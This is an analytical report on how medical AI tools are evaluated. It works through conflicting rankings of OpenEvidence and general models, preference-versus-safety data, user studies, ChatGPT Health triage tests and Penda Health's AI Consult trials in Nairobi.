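The general models are clearly ahead in the last two columns. On MedQA, Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions out of 500. Although the physicians agreed poorly on individual answers, all 12 ranked the general models above the clinical tools, so a few unusual graders can't explain the panel's result.

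The physicians also flagged answers that contained harmful content, and the team found no significant difference between systems (p = 0.55). This is weak evidence that the systems were equally safe, because very few answers may have counted as harmful. The test statistic, Cochran's Q, was 4.00, which is the value that would result if only two of the 600 answers counted as harmful and they came from different systems. Larger counts can also give 4.00, so this is only a guess. The agreement on harm flags implies that about 7% of pairs of graders disagreed. Since a split among three graders puts two of the three pairs in disagreement, the graders would have split on roughly one answer in ten, or about 60. If both inferences are right, the team probably counted an answer as harmful only when most of its graders flagged it, which excluded nearly all the answers flagged by a single grader.

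The tools differed more in the graders' written comments. For answers that scored 1 or 2 on any quality, the team sorted the comments by type of error. Graders noted missing safety-critical information in twelve comments on OpenEvidence, eight on Google's summary, four each on GPT-5.2 and Claude, three on UpToDate and two on Gemini. Comments were optional and the team devised the categories afterwards, so the counts are rough. But they suggest that a flag for harmful content can miss errors of omission, which made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM.

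### The Real-POCQi panel

Feng and colleagues summarised their comparisons as a win difference, which is the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. Ties count for neither side. Against GPT-5.5 on accuracy, for example, OpenEvidence won 45.0% and lost 14.7%, a difference of about 30 percentage points. The table shows each system's average win difference against the other three, using only comparisons by doctors who saw answers without citations.

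| Quality | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |

None of the five qualities is harm.

The two panels' results also conflict partly because the panels measured different things. The NYU physicians rated clarity, on which OpenEvidence had its lowest score, 2.84. If the overall score is a plain average of the four qualities, OpenEvidence averaged 3.37 on the other three, which is closer to the general models' overall scores but still below them. In its replies to reviewers, the NYU team called OpenEvidence's correctness "comparable" and said its weakness was communication, but it also described two tiers "across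 all dimensions".

Feng and colleagues did not ask about clarity, but two of their five questions were about sources, which should favour a product that looks up literature. Doctors who saw the citations favoured OpenEvidence even more. Its win difference rose from 26.2 to 59.7 for verifiability and from 24.7 to 35.7 for accuracy. The citations may have helped doctors check the answers, revealed which product the answers came from, or simply looked impressive. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*, examined 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence gave in reply to 150 prompts and confirmed none as invented. They did not test whether the references supported the claims. Replies averaged 33 citations, so a doctor who spends two minutes on a comparison can't have tested that either. Eric Oermann, the senior author of the NYU study,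 argues in *Daily News Clip* (2026) that tools of this kind can retrieve the wrong references.

Differences in the qualities rated can't fully explain why the panels' rankings differ. OpenEvidence led by 24.7 points on accuracy alone, but the NYU panel did not find it ahead on correctness.

### Where the questions came from

The NYU questions came from doctors who had already chosen a GPT service, and Feng and colleagues' questions came from doctors who had already chosen OpenEvidence. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Adam Rodman says he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for tricky cases. If many doctors do the same, each set of questions favours the kind of product whose users supplied it.

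Feng and colleagues narrowed their set further by keeping only the first question of each conversation and removing requests for translation, documentation or summaries. Half the questions they sampled contained details about a patient. Many of the published examples are short factual questions, such as the size at which a lung nodule is called a mass.

HealthBench provides the best evidence on how the source of the questions affects rankings, because both teams used it. Feng and colleagues also had their doctors compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions. OpenEvidence still came first on all five qualities, but its lead on accuracy fell from 24.7 points to 14.1 (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 25.3). In the NYU study, OpenEvidence scored 14 to 25 points below the general models on HealthBench questions.

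The source of the questions probably affects the size of OpenEvidence's lead, but it can't be the only reason for the reversal. The two HealthBench results also differ in ways that could matter more. The NYU team had models judge the answers using rubrics, while Feng and colleagues had doctors judge them without rubrics, and the two teams tested different versions of OpenEvidence.

### Who graded the answers

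In their reply to the NYU study, Feng and colleagues point out that its 12 graders came from one institution and are not known to have been matched to questions in their specialties. Their own graders worked in 36 states and saw only questions in their specialties.

Specialty matching could explain the reversal only if specialists prefer OpenEvidence's answers where other doctors prefer those of general models. This could happen if, for example, the general models write fluent answers with mistakes that only a specialist would notice, but neither study tested this. Feng and colleagues matched all their graders, so they had no unmatched group for comparison.

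Matched specialists may also not be the right judges of everything. In October 2026, *JAMA* published a study of 271 million questions to OpenEvidence. *OpenEvidence : qui l'utilise, pour quelles questions et avec quels risques ?* (2026) reports that between 35% and 88% of doctors' questions, depending on specialty, fell outside the asker's own field. A cardiologist may be the best judge of whether an answer about heart failure is accurate, but the doctor reading it often works in another field and may need more explanation. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that matching may make ratings of clinical utility less reliable.

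Familiarity with a tool may also affect the rankings. Doctors with an OpenEvidence account gave it a 33.8-point lead for accuracy, compared with 22.6 points among doctors without one. The 11-point gap might come from habit, or the two groups might differ in other ways. If the NYU physicians were used to their hospital's GPT service, they could have had the opposite bias. But an 11-point effect in that direction would only halve the lead among doctors without an account, so familiarity alone probably doesn't explain the reversal.

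### Rating one answer or comparing two

The NYU physicians rated each answer on its own, while Feng and colleagues' doctors compared answers in pairs. The two methods can rank the same tools in opposite orders even if the graders have identical opinions, because an average rating reflects how much better one answer is than another, while a count of wins records only which answer was better.

Suppose that on 70 of 100 questions, tool A scores 4 and tool B scores 3. On the other 30, tool A scores 1 and tool B scores 4. Tool A wins 70% of the comparisons, for a win difference of +40, but its average score is 3.1 and tool B's is 3.3. For safety, the average is the better guide here because tool A fails badly on 30 questions.

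Feng and colleagues' data make this explanation unlikely. When they counted only comparisons where a doctor called one answer "much better", OpenEvidence still led on accuracy at +9.6, followed by Claude at +2.8, Gemini at +0.2 and GPT-5.5 at −12.6. If OpenEvidence had won many comparisons narrowly and lost a few badly, this stricter count should have removed its lead.

The rule for refusals also matters for UpToDate, which declined 19% of the NYU queries. If each refusal scored 1 on every quality, UpToDate's other answers averaged

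(3.17 − 0.19 × 1) / 0.81 = 3.68,

which is slightly above Gemini's overall score. If the team left the refusals out, then 3.17 describes the answers themselves, and UpToDate really did write the weakest ones. The same question hardly affects OpenEvidence, because it refused so few queries.

Scores above 3.5 on a scale that ends at 4 leave little room to separate good answers, but a doctor who sees two good answers side by side can still prefer one. Comparisons are therefore more sensitive to small differences in quality. However, they don't show how good the answers are in absolute terms, so OpenEvidence's +24.7 would be the same whether all four systems were excellent or all four were dangerous.

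### Length and layout

Doctors in Feng and colleagues' study tended to favour the longer of two answers. The table splits the accuracy results by whether a system's answer was the longer or the shorter one. The last column gives a rough estimate of what each system would have scored if its answer had been the longer one half the time.

| System | When longer | When shorter | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
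| OpenEvidence | +35.9 | +17.2 | +26.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +7.1 | −20.9 | −6.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.1 | −25.5 | −9.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.1 | −23.2 | −10.6 |

GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, while the other three systems wrote answers of similar length. If answer lengths were balanced, GPT-5.5's accuracy score would be close to those of Claude and Gemini, so its short answers seem to explain much of its last-place ranking. This estimate is imprecise because GPT-5.5 wrote the longer answer only about 80 times.

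Answer length does not explain OpenEvidence's first place. It led on accuracy even when its answer was the shorter one, and its average answer was no longer than Claude's or Gemini's.

Layout is a more likely explanation. Feng and colleagues showed every answer in the same format. The NYU team kept each system's own headings, structure and length, and rejected a reviewer's suggestion to make them uniform. The team argued that doctors see these features in practice, so removing them would hide real differences in usability. That choice makes sense for a hospital deciding which product to buy, but it means layout could lower a product's score in the NYU study and have little effect in Feng's. In the NYU physicians' comments, 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised answers concerned OpenEvidence.

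### Model versions and access

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only general model that appears in both studies. It scored well above OpenEvidence in the NYU test, but the doctors in Feng and colleagues' study preferred OpenEvidence to it on accuracy in 40.6% of comparisons and rated Gemini slightly below average overall. Unless Google changed Gemini substantially after the preview version that NYU used, a decline in the general models can't explain the different results. OpenEvidence may have improved between February, when NYU collected its answers to the 100 queries, and June, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much without version numbers.

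OpenEvidence changes quickly. It scored 89.6% on MedQA in the NYU study, and Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that the company's Darwin model scored 100% in September 2026. Some of MedQA's answer keys are probably wrong, so a model with a perfect score may have matched a few errors.

Timing distorts the NYU study's automated scores. When the team revised its paper, it tested new general models in February 2026 but kept the clinical tools' benchmark answers from September and November 2025. The MedQA and HealthBench results therefore compare answers collected up to five months apart. The panel's results don't have this problem, because the team collected new answers from the clinical tools for the panel's 100 queries.

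The teams also accessed OpenEvidence differently. NYU's researchers typed questions into the website, as a doctor would, because they had no access to an API, the connection that lets one program query another. Feng and colleagues used OpenEvidence's API, partly because copying text from the website can cut answers short or spoil their formatting. Such damage could explain OpenEvidence's low score for clarity, but only if copying harmed its text in particular, because NYU also copied UpToDate's answers from a website and those drew only one complaint about disorganisation.

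Neither web access nor random variation between answers explains the different rankings, because both teams let the general models search the web and used settings that minimise such variation.

### OpenEvidence's part in the survey

OpenEvidence supplied the questions for Real-POCQi, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the doctors. It began emailing them on 16 June 2026, four days after the NYU study appeared, so it had an obvious interest in the result. Feng and colleagues do not work for the company. They specified the analysis in advance, and the statistician who ran it did not know which system was which.

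These precautions guard against bias in the analysis much better than against bias in the choice of questions. The questions came from OpenEvidence's own users in the week before the test, and a company naturally tunes its product to what its users ask, so the sample can favour the product without anyone cheating. OpenEvidence's lead on HealthBench, a benchmark it did not supply, is some reassurance, though the company ran that part of the survey too.

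OpenEvidence asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the NYU study and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, according to Spichak. The company claims that the researchers had asked for access to its API to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after it declined. Oermann replied that the team stands by its results and disclosed its interests as the journal requires, but the exchange doesn't establish which answers were better.

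The two studies differ in how much of their results outsiders can check. Feng and colleagues published their questions, answers and ratings, so a sceptical hospital can have its own doctors grade the same material. The NYU team published its grading guide and some sample questions but not the full set. UpToDate criticised the NYU study for this, and Feng and colleagues say they can't work out exactly why the results differ without the full set.

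Unequal API access is a problem for independent testing generally. If a company gives API access only to testers it chooses to work with, everyone else has to use the website and will face the objection that their comparison was unfair. A hospital can make API access a condition of considering the product.

### An experiment to separate the causes

The evidence suggests that length and familiarity are not the main cause of the different rankings, and question source appears to be a partial cause. OpenEvidence's updates, the layout of the answers, specialty matching and the grading method remain possible causes. The two studies differed in all four, so further analysis of their published results cannot separate their effects.

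The cheapest way forward is to exchange the answers. Each team's method would then grade the material that the other team collected.

| Answers | Graded by NYU's method | Graded by Feng and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| NYU queries, February 2026 | General models led | Not yet tested |
| Real-POCQi, June 2026 | OpenEvidence's rank not yet tested | OpenEvidence led |

If OpenEvidence leads on the June answers and trails on the February answers under both methods, the rankings differ because of the questions, the tool versions or how the teams obtained the text. If the ranking changes with the method, the cause is the graders, the scale or the qualities they rated.

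The June answers are public, so the test on them could start at once. If the gap between two systems' average scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 1, about 90 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 0.3 points, close to the gap NYU found. With four systems and three graders per answer, the test would need 1,080 ratings, which would cost about $10,800 at $10 each.

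A second stage would separate the causes further. Testers could put both sets of questions to the current systems on the same day, through the website and the API. They could then randomise separately whether specialists in the field or other doctors judge the answers, whether the answers appear in their original layout or a plain one, and whether the doctors rate or compare them. This would show how much each choice affects the ranking. The NYU team would have to take part, since only it has all 100 queries.

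### Preference and safety from the same clinician

A hospital that uses pairwise comparisons also needs to know whether doctors prefer the safer answer. The MOOVE platform offers the most direct evidence, because its clinicians both chose between two answers and rated each one. In August 2026, Elhassan and colleagues published results from 26,804 comparisons of answers from 13 models, made by at least 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries. The clinicians rated harmlessness and accuracy from −2 to +2, and −1 or below meant a clinically meaningful failure.

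The researchers concluded that preference is "a poor proxy" for safety, based partly on the 5,168 comparisons with complete data, about a fifth of the total. They report how often the preferred answer was rated lower than the rejected one, and how often it was rated no higher. The difference between the two figures is the share of ties.

| Quality | Preferred answer rated lower | Rated the same | Rated higher |
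|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 36.9% | 61.0% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0% | 41.3% | 54.7% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 39.1% | 58.5% |

Clinicians' preferences seem to follow their own views of safety quite closely when they rate one answer as safer than the other. When a clinician rated one answer as less harmful, they also preferred it in 93% of cases (54.0 / 58.0). For accuracy, the figure is 97%. The paper stresses that the preferred answer was no better for harmlessness in 46.0% of comparisons, but 42 of those 46 percentage points are ties. A doctor has to choose between equally safe answers on other grounds, and there is nothing wrong with that.

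They also bear on the dispute over OpenEvidence. If the same clinicians rarely contradict their ratings when they compare two answers, switching from ratings to comparisons is unlikely by itself to reverse a ranking. The agreement between ratings and comparisons may be somewhat inflated, since a doctor who has chosen one answer over another may rate it more generously.

Elhassan and colleagues also argue that superficial features influence preference more than safety does. They tried to predict each choice from different sets of features and measured the fit with a pseudo-R², where 0 means the features don't help and 1 means perfect prediction. The pseudo-R² was 0.551 for ratings of accuracy and harmlessness, and 0.588 for length, clarity and completeness, which they call the surface signal. Whether an answer refused or told the reader to seek further care made almost no difference.

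The two sets of features overlap heavily. The safety ratings alone gave a fit of 0.551, the surface features alone gave 0.588, and the two together gave only 0.731. Adding the surface features to the safety ratings improved the fit by 0.180, and adding the safety ratings to the surface features improved it by 0.143. The remaining 0.408 could be attributed to either set, because answers that are safer and more accurate also tend to be clearer and more complete. Calling completeness a "surface" feature is also misleading, because an answer that leaves out when the 78-year-old woman should seek help is less safe.

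The data show that presentation and completeness influence doctors' choices about as much as safety ratings do, but they don't show that doctors choose style over safety.

### Why a winning model can still be unsafe

The results for whole models support a more modest version of the paper's warning. Clinicians' two favourite models were GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with preference scores of 0.82 and 0.73. A gap of 0.09 on this scale means that clinicians would choose GPT-OSS over Gemini about 52% of the time, so a hospital that looked only at preference would have considered them nearly equal. Yet 18.0% of GPT-OSS's harmlessness ratings were failures, compared with 7.2% of Gemini's.

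Even this comparison is imperfect, because the models did not all answer the same questions. Neither of these two models had image-based tasks, which removes one large difference, but their written questions may still have varied in difficulty. The problem is much worse for other models. GPT-4o came last in preference and had an accuracy failure rate of 35.4%, but some of its cases involved reading electrocardiograms, and its failure rate on those was 53.3%. Elhassan and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models by safety.

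Two other results in the paper deserve no weight because they don't match its own table of 12 models. The paper reports a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures across models, but the table gives a correlation close to zero. It also reports harmlessness failure rates of 22.6% for short answers and 49.7% for long ones, although no model in the table has a rate above 18.0%.

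Elhassan and colleagues propose correcting the ranking by reversing any vote in which the clinician rated the rejected answer as more accurate or less harmful. This changed the order of the models, but it can't help when both answers are equally bad, which only an absolute rating would show. If two models both recommend trimethoprim for the 78-year-old woman without mentioning potassium, one still wins the comparison, and the correction doesn't reverse the vote.

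A hospital can ask the same doctors to rate the harm in each answer and to choose between the two. This adds little work, since they have to read the answers anyway. They should rate the harm first, so that their preference is less likely to influence the rating.

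## Errors that appear only when people use the model

Even a careful harm rating applies only to the text that the grader read. When people use the model, they decide what to tell it, read the reply, often in a hurry, and follow some of it. A safe answer can still lead to a bad prescription if the doctor overlooks a warning about potassium.

### Doctors with a model at hand

Wu and colleagues recruited 101 fully qualified American physicians, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine, and had each write management plans for six of NOHARM's 100 original cases. For two cases, the doctors could use the internet and medical references but no AI. For another two, they also had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for the remaining two they could use anything, including commercial AI tools. Wu and colleagues varied the order between doctors so that practice or tiredness would not favour one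 condition. The software that had scored the models then scored all 606 plans.

The doctors' F1 scores were higher in both conditions that allowed AI (adjusted p < 0.05), although Wu and colleagues call the gains modest. The gap was larger between doctors who actually used AI and those who didn't (p < 0.001). That comparison is weaker evidence, because the doctors who chose to use AI may already have been more careful.

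Even with AI, the doctors scored below the leading models working alone, partly because many hardly used it. Only 72 of the 101 sent the supplied assistant any messages, and they did so on 222 (55%) of the 404 cases where the rules allowed AI. They averaged 1.8 messages per case. The transcripts also show that doctors often left the assistant's appropriate suggestions out of their plans.

Wu and colleagues calculate that if the doctors had added all of the assistant's recommendations to their plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the original plans and the recommendations alone. The doctors must therefore have known things that the recommendations left out. The calculation probably exaggerates the possible gain, because NOHARM deducts little for unnecessary actions, which favours combined plans. Some of the "ignored" advice may also be follow-up advice that doctors would give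 a patient without writing it down, although the instructions asked for a complete plan.

A simple calculation shows why a panel's score for the model alone says little about the doctor's final plan. Suppose that doctors working alone leave out a vital action in 20% of cases. They consult the model in 55% of cases, it names the missing action 95% of the time, and they adopt its suggestion half the time. If these rates are independent, the omission rate falls to

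20% × (1 − 0.55 × 0.95 × 0.5) = 14.8%.

A model that names the action 99% of the time would lower the rate only to 14.6%. If doctors instead adopted 80% of the original model's suggestions, the rate would fall to 11.6%. A panel would correctly rank the 99% model higher, but the hospital would gain far more by getting doctors to act on the advice they already receive.

An earlier randomised trial of physicians using GPT-4 on hypothetical cases measured potential harm directly. *Better Together* (2025), an article from the Boston hospital BIDMC, reports that 3.7% of the responses written with AI could have caused mild to moderate harm, compared with 5.3% of those written without it. The potential for severe harm was nearly the same in both groups.

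### Members of the public

People without medical training have a harder task, because they may not know which symptoms matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios and asked what kind of care each one called for, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and which conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search.

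The table shows how often each model or its users named at least one relevant condition.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, during a conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition about 26 percentage points less often in conversation with users than when given the whole scenario, mostly, it seems, because users left out facts or the model misread them. Users' answers then included a relevant condition at least 34 points less often than the conversations did. The control group did better than the users of any model, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

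The choice of care matters more for safety. The models alone chose correctly in 48.8% to 64.7% of cases. People using the models chose correctly in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better or worse than the control group.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added more symptoms. Two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Users were also poor at choosing among the models' suggestions. Conversations included an average of 2.21 suggested conditions, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

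The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully than someone reading about one. The models also date from 2024. Newer ones may be better at gathering information, but this was still the weakest area for most of the leading models in the InclusionMed Collaboration's November 2026 tests.

### Whether cheaper tests predicted the result

Bean and colleagues tested whether they could have predicted these failures without recruiting participants. They selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios and compared each model's score on them with its users' results. The scores were largely unrelated to the users' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

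The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model instructed to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated users chose the right care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both higher rates than for real people. They were also much too consistent. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated users were either all right or all wrong about which care to choose. Their scores only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard when choosing care, and did not predict which ones they would find hard when naming conditions.

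The study is good evidence that neither test can stand in for real users, but weaker evidence that exam scores are unrelated to how well people do. Some MedQA subsets were tiny, with ten questions on bleeding around the brain and six on tinnitus. A score based on ten questions can easily be 20 points too high or too low by chance, which would hide a moderate correlation. With only three models, the study also can't show whether models with higher overall exam scores tend to help their users more.

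### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that suggests how urgently someone should see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the service on 60 written cases. No members of the public took part, but the researchers varied details a user might mention, such as a relative's reassurance or trouble paying for care. Each case had 16 versions, for a total of 960 responses.

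In the study's most alarming result, the service recommended too little urgency in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (51.6%). It advised these patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when they needed to go to an emergency department.

That figure depends heavily on two clinical scenarios. The service underrated a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. If responses within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 64 responses provide about as much information as four independent ones. The service made no such errors in 128 responses about four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and counting those responses would lower the rate to 17%. In another small test, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini recommended the emergency department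 for all five emergencies.

The study shows a serious weakness in handling worsening asthma, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies. The format may also have made the asthma result look worse, because the service had to choose one of four levels of urgency. In an ordinary conversation, it could have advised seeing a doctor the next day and calling an ambulance if the patient struggled to speak. But a real user might leave out details that the written cases supplied. Adding test results and examination findings, which most people don't have at home, raised accuracy on the clear cases from 54.6% to 77.9%.

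Details that users add can also change the advice. When the borderline cases mentioned friends or relatives who played down the symptoms, the recommended urgency changed in 13.3% of responses, compared with 3.3% without such remarks. Nearly all the changed recommendations were still clinically acceptable.

A more troubling example concerns a patient who had thought about taking an overdose. The service displayed a crisis line banner in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood results. A panel that grades only the model's text would probably never see the banner, because it is part of the product's interface.

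### The same tool before and after coaching

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has run one of the most thorough tests of a language model in live care. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officers' notes during the visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for moderate concerns and a red alert that the clinician must acknowledge.

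Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Penda randomly assigned the tool to half the clinicians at each clinic. Without knowing about the tool, a panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, graded the notes from 5,666 visits on a five-point scale, where a 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. The last two columns are estimates calculated from the published relative and absolute reductions.

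| Part of the visit | Relative fall in errors | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 28% | 19% |
| Tests | 10.3% | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 57% | 49% |

The graders saw only the notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. A clinician who had always asked about allergies, but now writes the answer down, would appear to have improved. This may partly explain why history-taking improved most. The graders also agreed poorly on which visits contained an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. Random disagreement of that kind usually makes a real difference look smaller, so it doesn't account for the result. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the graders and took part in the analysis.

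At first, clinicians often ignored the alerts. In the first month, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, both among clinicians who could see the alerts and in the comparison group, where Penda ran the tool silently. Penda then made the tool faster, adjusted the alerts, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of unresolved alerts fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month and 12.7% afterwards. The confidence intervals for those two figures overlap, but the change in unresolved alerts makes a real improvement likely. A panel that graded only the model's advice could not have predicted this improvement.

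Staff can develop alert fatigue, meaning they stop paying attention to alerts because too many are unhelpful. In early testing, AI Consult raised red alerts over missing details that Penda's clinicians did not routinely record, and acknowledging one alert could set off another. Even in the main study, the physicians found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits that ended with a red alert on the diagnosis. Green ticks could mislead too, as the physicians found treatment errors in about a third of the visits where the tool gave the treatment a green tick.

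### From fewer errors to healthier patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at the same network that measured what happened to patients. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers, who saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14. Two of six Kenyan family physicians independently reviewed each possible failure without knowing which group the patient was in.

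Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio for failure with the tool was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which is compatible with a substantial benefit or a slight harm. Michigan Public (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but that figure is adjusted, and the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. The adjustment may have reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the control group.

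The six physicians also graded notes from 2,000 visits and found better diagnoses and treatment plans with the tool. The odds of a better grade for treatment plans were 1.71 times as high with the tool as without it. Grades improved without a detectable benefit to patients, as in the 2025 study, where 3.8% of patients with the tool and 4.3% without it reported that they were not feeling better.

The simplest explanation is that most errors in primary care don't lead to treatment failure. The 2025 graders found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet treatment failed for about 2% of patients in the trial. If the tool reduced failures by the same 12.7% as it reduced treatment errors, the rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.75%. Detecting that drop reliably would take about 134,000 patients, according to the standard formula with the trial's own allowance for clustering. Michigan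 Public reports a similar figure, 139,000. The trial was designed to detect a halving of the failure rate, which was far too optimistic.

Two features of the trial could also have made the tool look less useful. The researchers added no incentives to use it, unlike in the earlier study. Penda had offered a previous version throughout its clinics since 2024, so many control clinicians had probably already learned from it.

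### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested for it in two online experiments with 223 doctors, described in *Врачи продолжали доверять ошибочным подсказкам искусственного интеллекта вопреки данным о выздоровлении* (Хусаинов, 2026). The doctors imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug, while an AI system labelled each patient as more or less likely to respond. After each decision, they learned whether the patient had recovered. Many kept following wrong labels despite the evidence, and in one experiment the participants failed to notice that the drug did nothing. The participants had only the labels and the results to go on, so doctors who know a disease well would probably do better.

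The best evidence from live care appears to show the same bias. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,469 visits from 2024, when Penda's clinicians had to press a button to get advice. A panel of Kenyan physicians read the notes written before the advice, the advice and the final notes. The panel judged 115 pieces of advice potentially harmful, and 67 of them (58%) appeared at least partly in the final notes. By contrast, the advice removed or reduced the risk in only 118 of the 547 visits (22%) where the original notes raised a safety concern. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice.

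The contrast between 58% and 22% probably overstates how readily clinicians accept bad advice. The researchers re-examined the 37 cases with major concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who then changed nothing would count as having followed harmful advice, while one who changed nothing after good advice would count as having ignored it. Since clinicians changed nothing in 62% of visits, inertia alone could produce much of the gap. To measure automation bias, a panel should separately count the cases where the clinician's original plan was safe and the model made it worse.

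In the 2025 trial, clinicians more often failed to act on good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of those visits and partly in 57.3%. The panel thought the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were justified only 28.4% of the time.

### What a panel could see

A panel can detect most of these failures, but only if it reads more than the model's answer.

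| Failure | A single answer | The whole conversation | Plans before and after the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user leaves out a key fact | No | Yes, with the patient's record | Only if the panel also sees the question |
| The user ignores good advice | No | Rarely | Yes |
| The user accepts wrong advice | Shows only that the advice is wrong | Rarely | Yes |
| Alert fatigue | No | No | Only over many visits |

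A doctor might ask the model how to treat a 78-year-old woman's bladder infection without mentioning that she takes spironolactone. A panel would need the patient's record to notice the omission. If the doctor then prescribes trimethoprim, the prescription alone doesn't show whether the model recommended it, the doctor overrode a warning, or the doctor never asked the model about it.

Alert fatigue is hardest to identify, because a clinician may have a good reason to dismiss any one alert. A hospital would need to track how often clinicians dismiss alerts that the panel considers correct, and whether that rate rises over time. It would also need a comparison group, because clinicians also revise their plans without help. In the review of 2024 visits, 13 final notes contained a new risk that the model had not suggested. Penda later showed the advice to half the clinicians and ran the tool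 silently for the rest, which gives a panel comparable plans from both groups.

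## Which failures each test misses and how to order the tests

A comparison like Penda's takes months, so a hospital should first find what failures it can with quicker tests. The table rates six methods against ten kinds of failure. "Usually" means that a competent tester would normally catch the failure, "sometimes" means that catching it depends on the cases or on an extra step, and "missed" means that the test in its ordinary form would rarely reveal it. The ratings are judgements, not measured detection rates. Those for silent running apply when specialists read a sample of the output.

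| Failure | Exam questions | Rubric with model judge | Expert panel | Harm scoring | Study with users | Silent running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Harmful recommendation | Sometimes | Sometimes | Usually | Usually | Sometimes | Usually |
| Omission | Missed | Sometimes | Sometimes | Usually | Sometimes | Sometimes |
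| Fabricated fact or citation | Missed | Sometimes | Sometimes | Missed | Missed | Sometimes |
| Failure to ask for missing information | Missed | Sometimes | Sometimes | Missed | Usually | Sometimes |
| Instability under rewording | Sometimes | Sometimes | Missed | Usually | Sometimes | Missed |
| Rare severe error | Missed | Sometimes | Missed | Sometimes | Missed | Sometimes |
| Error confined to one specialty or patient group | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Missed | Sometimes |
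| Misuse by the reader | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Usually | Missed |
| Change after an update | Sometimes | Usually | Missed | Usually | Missed | Sometimes |

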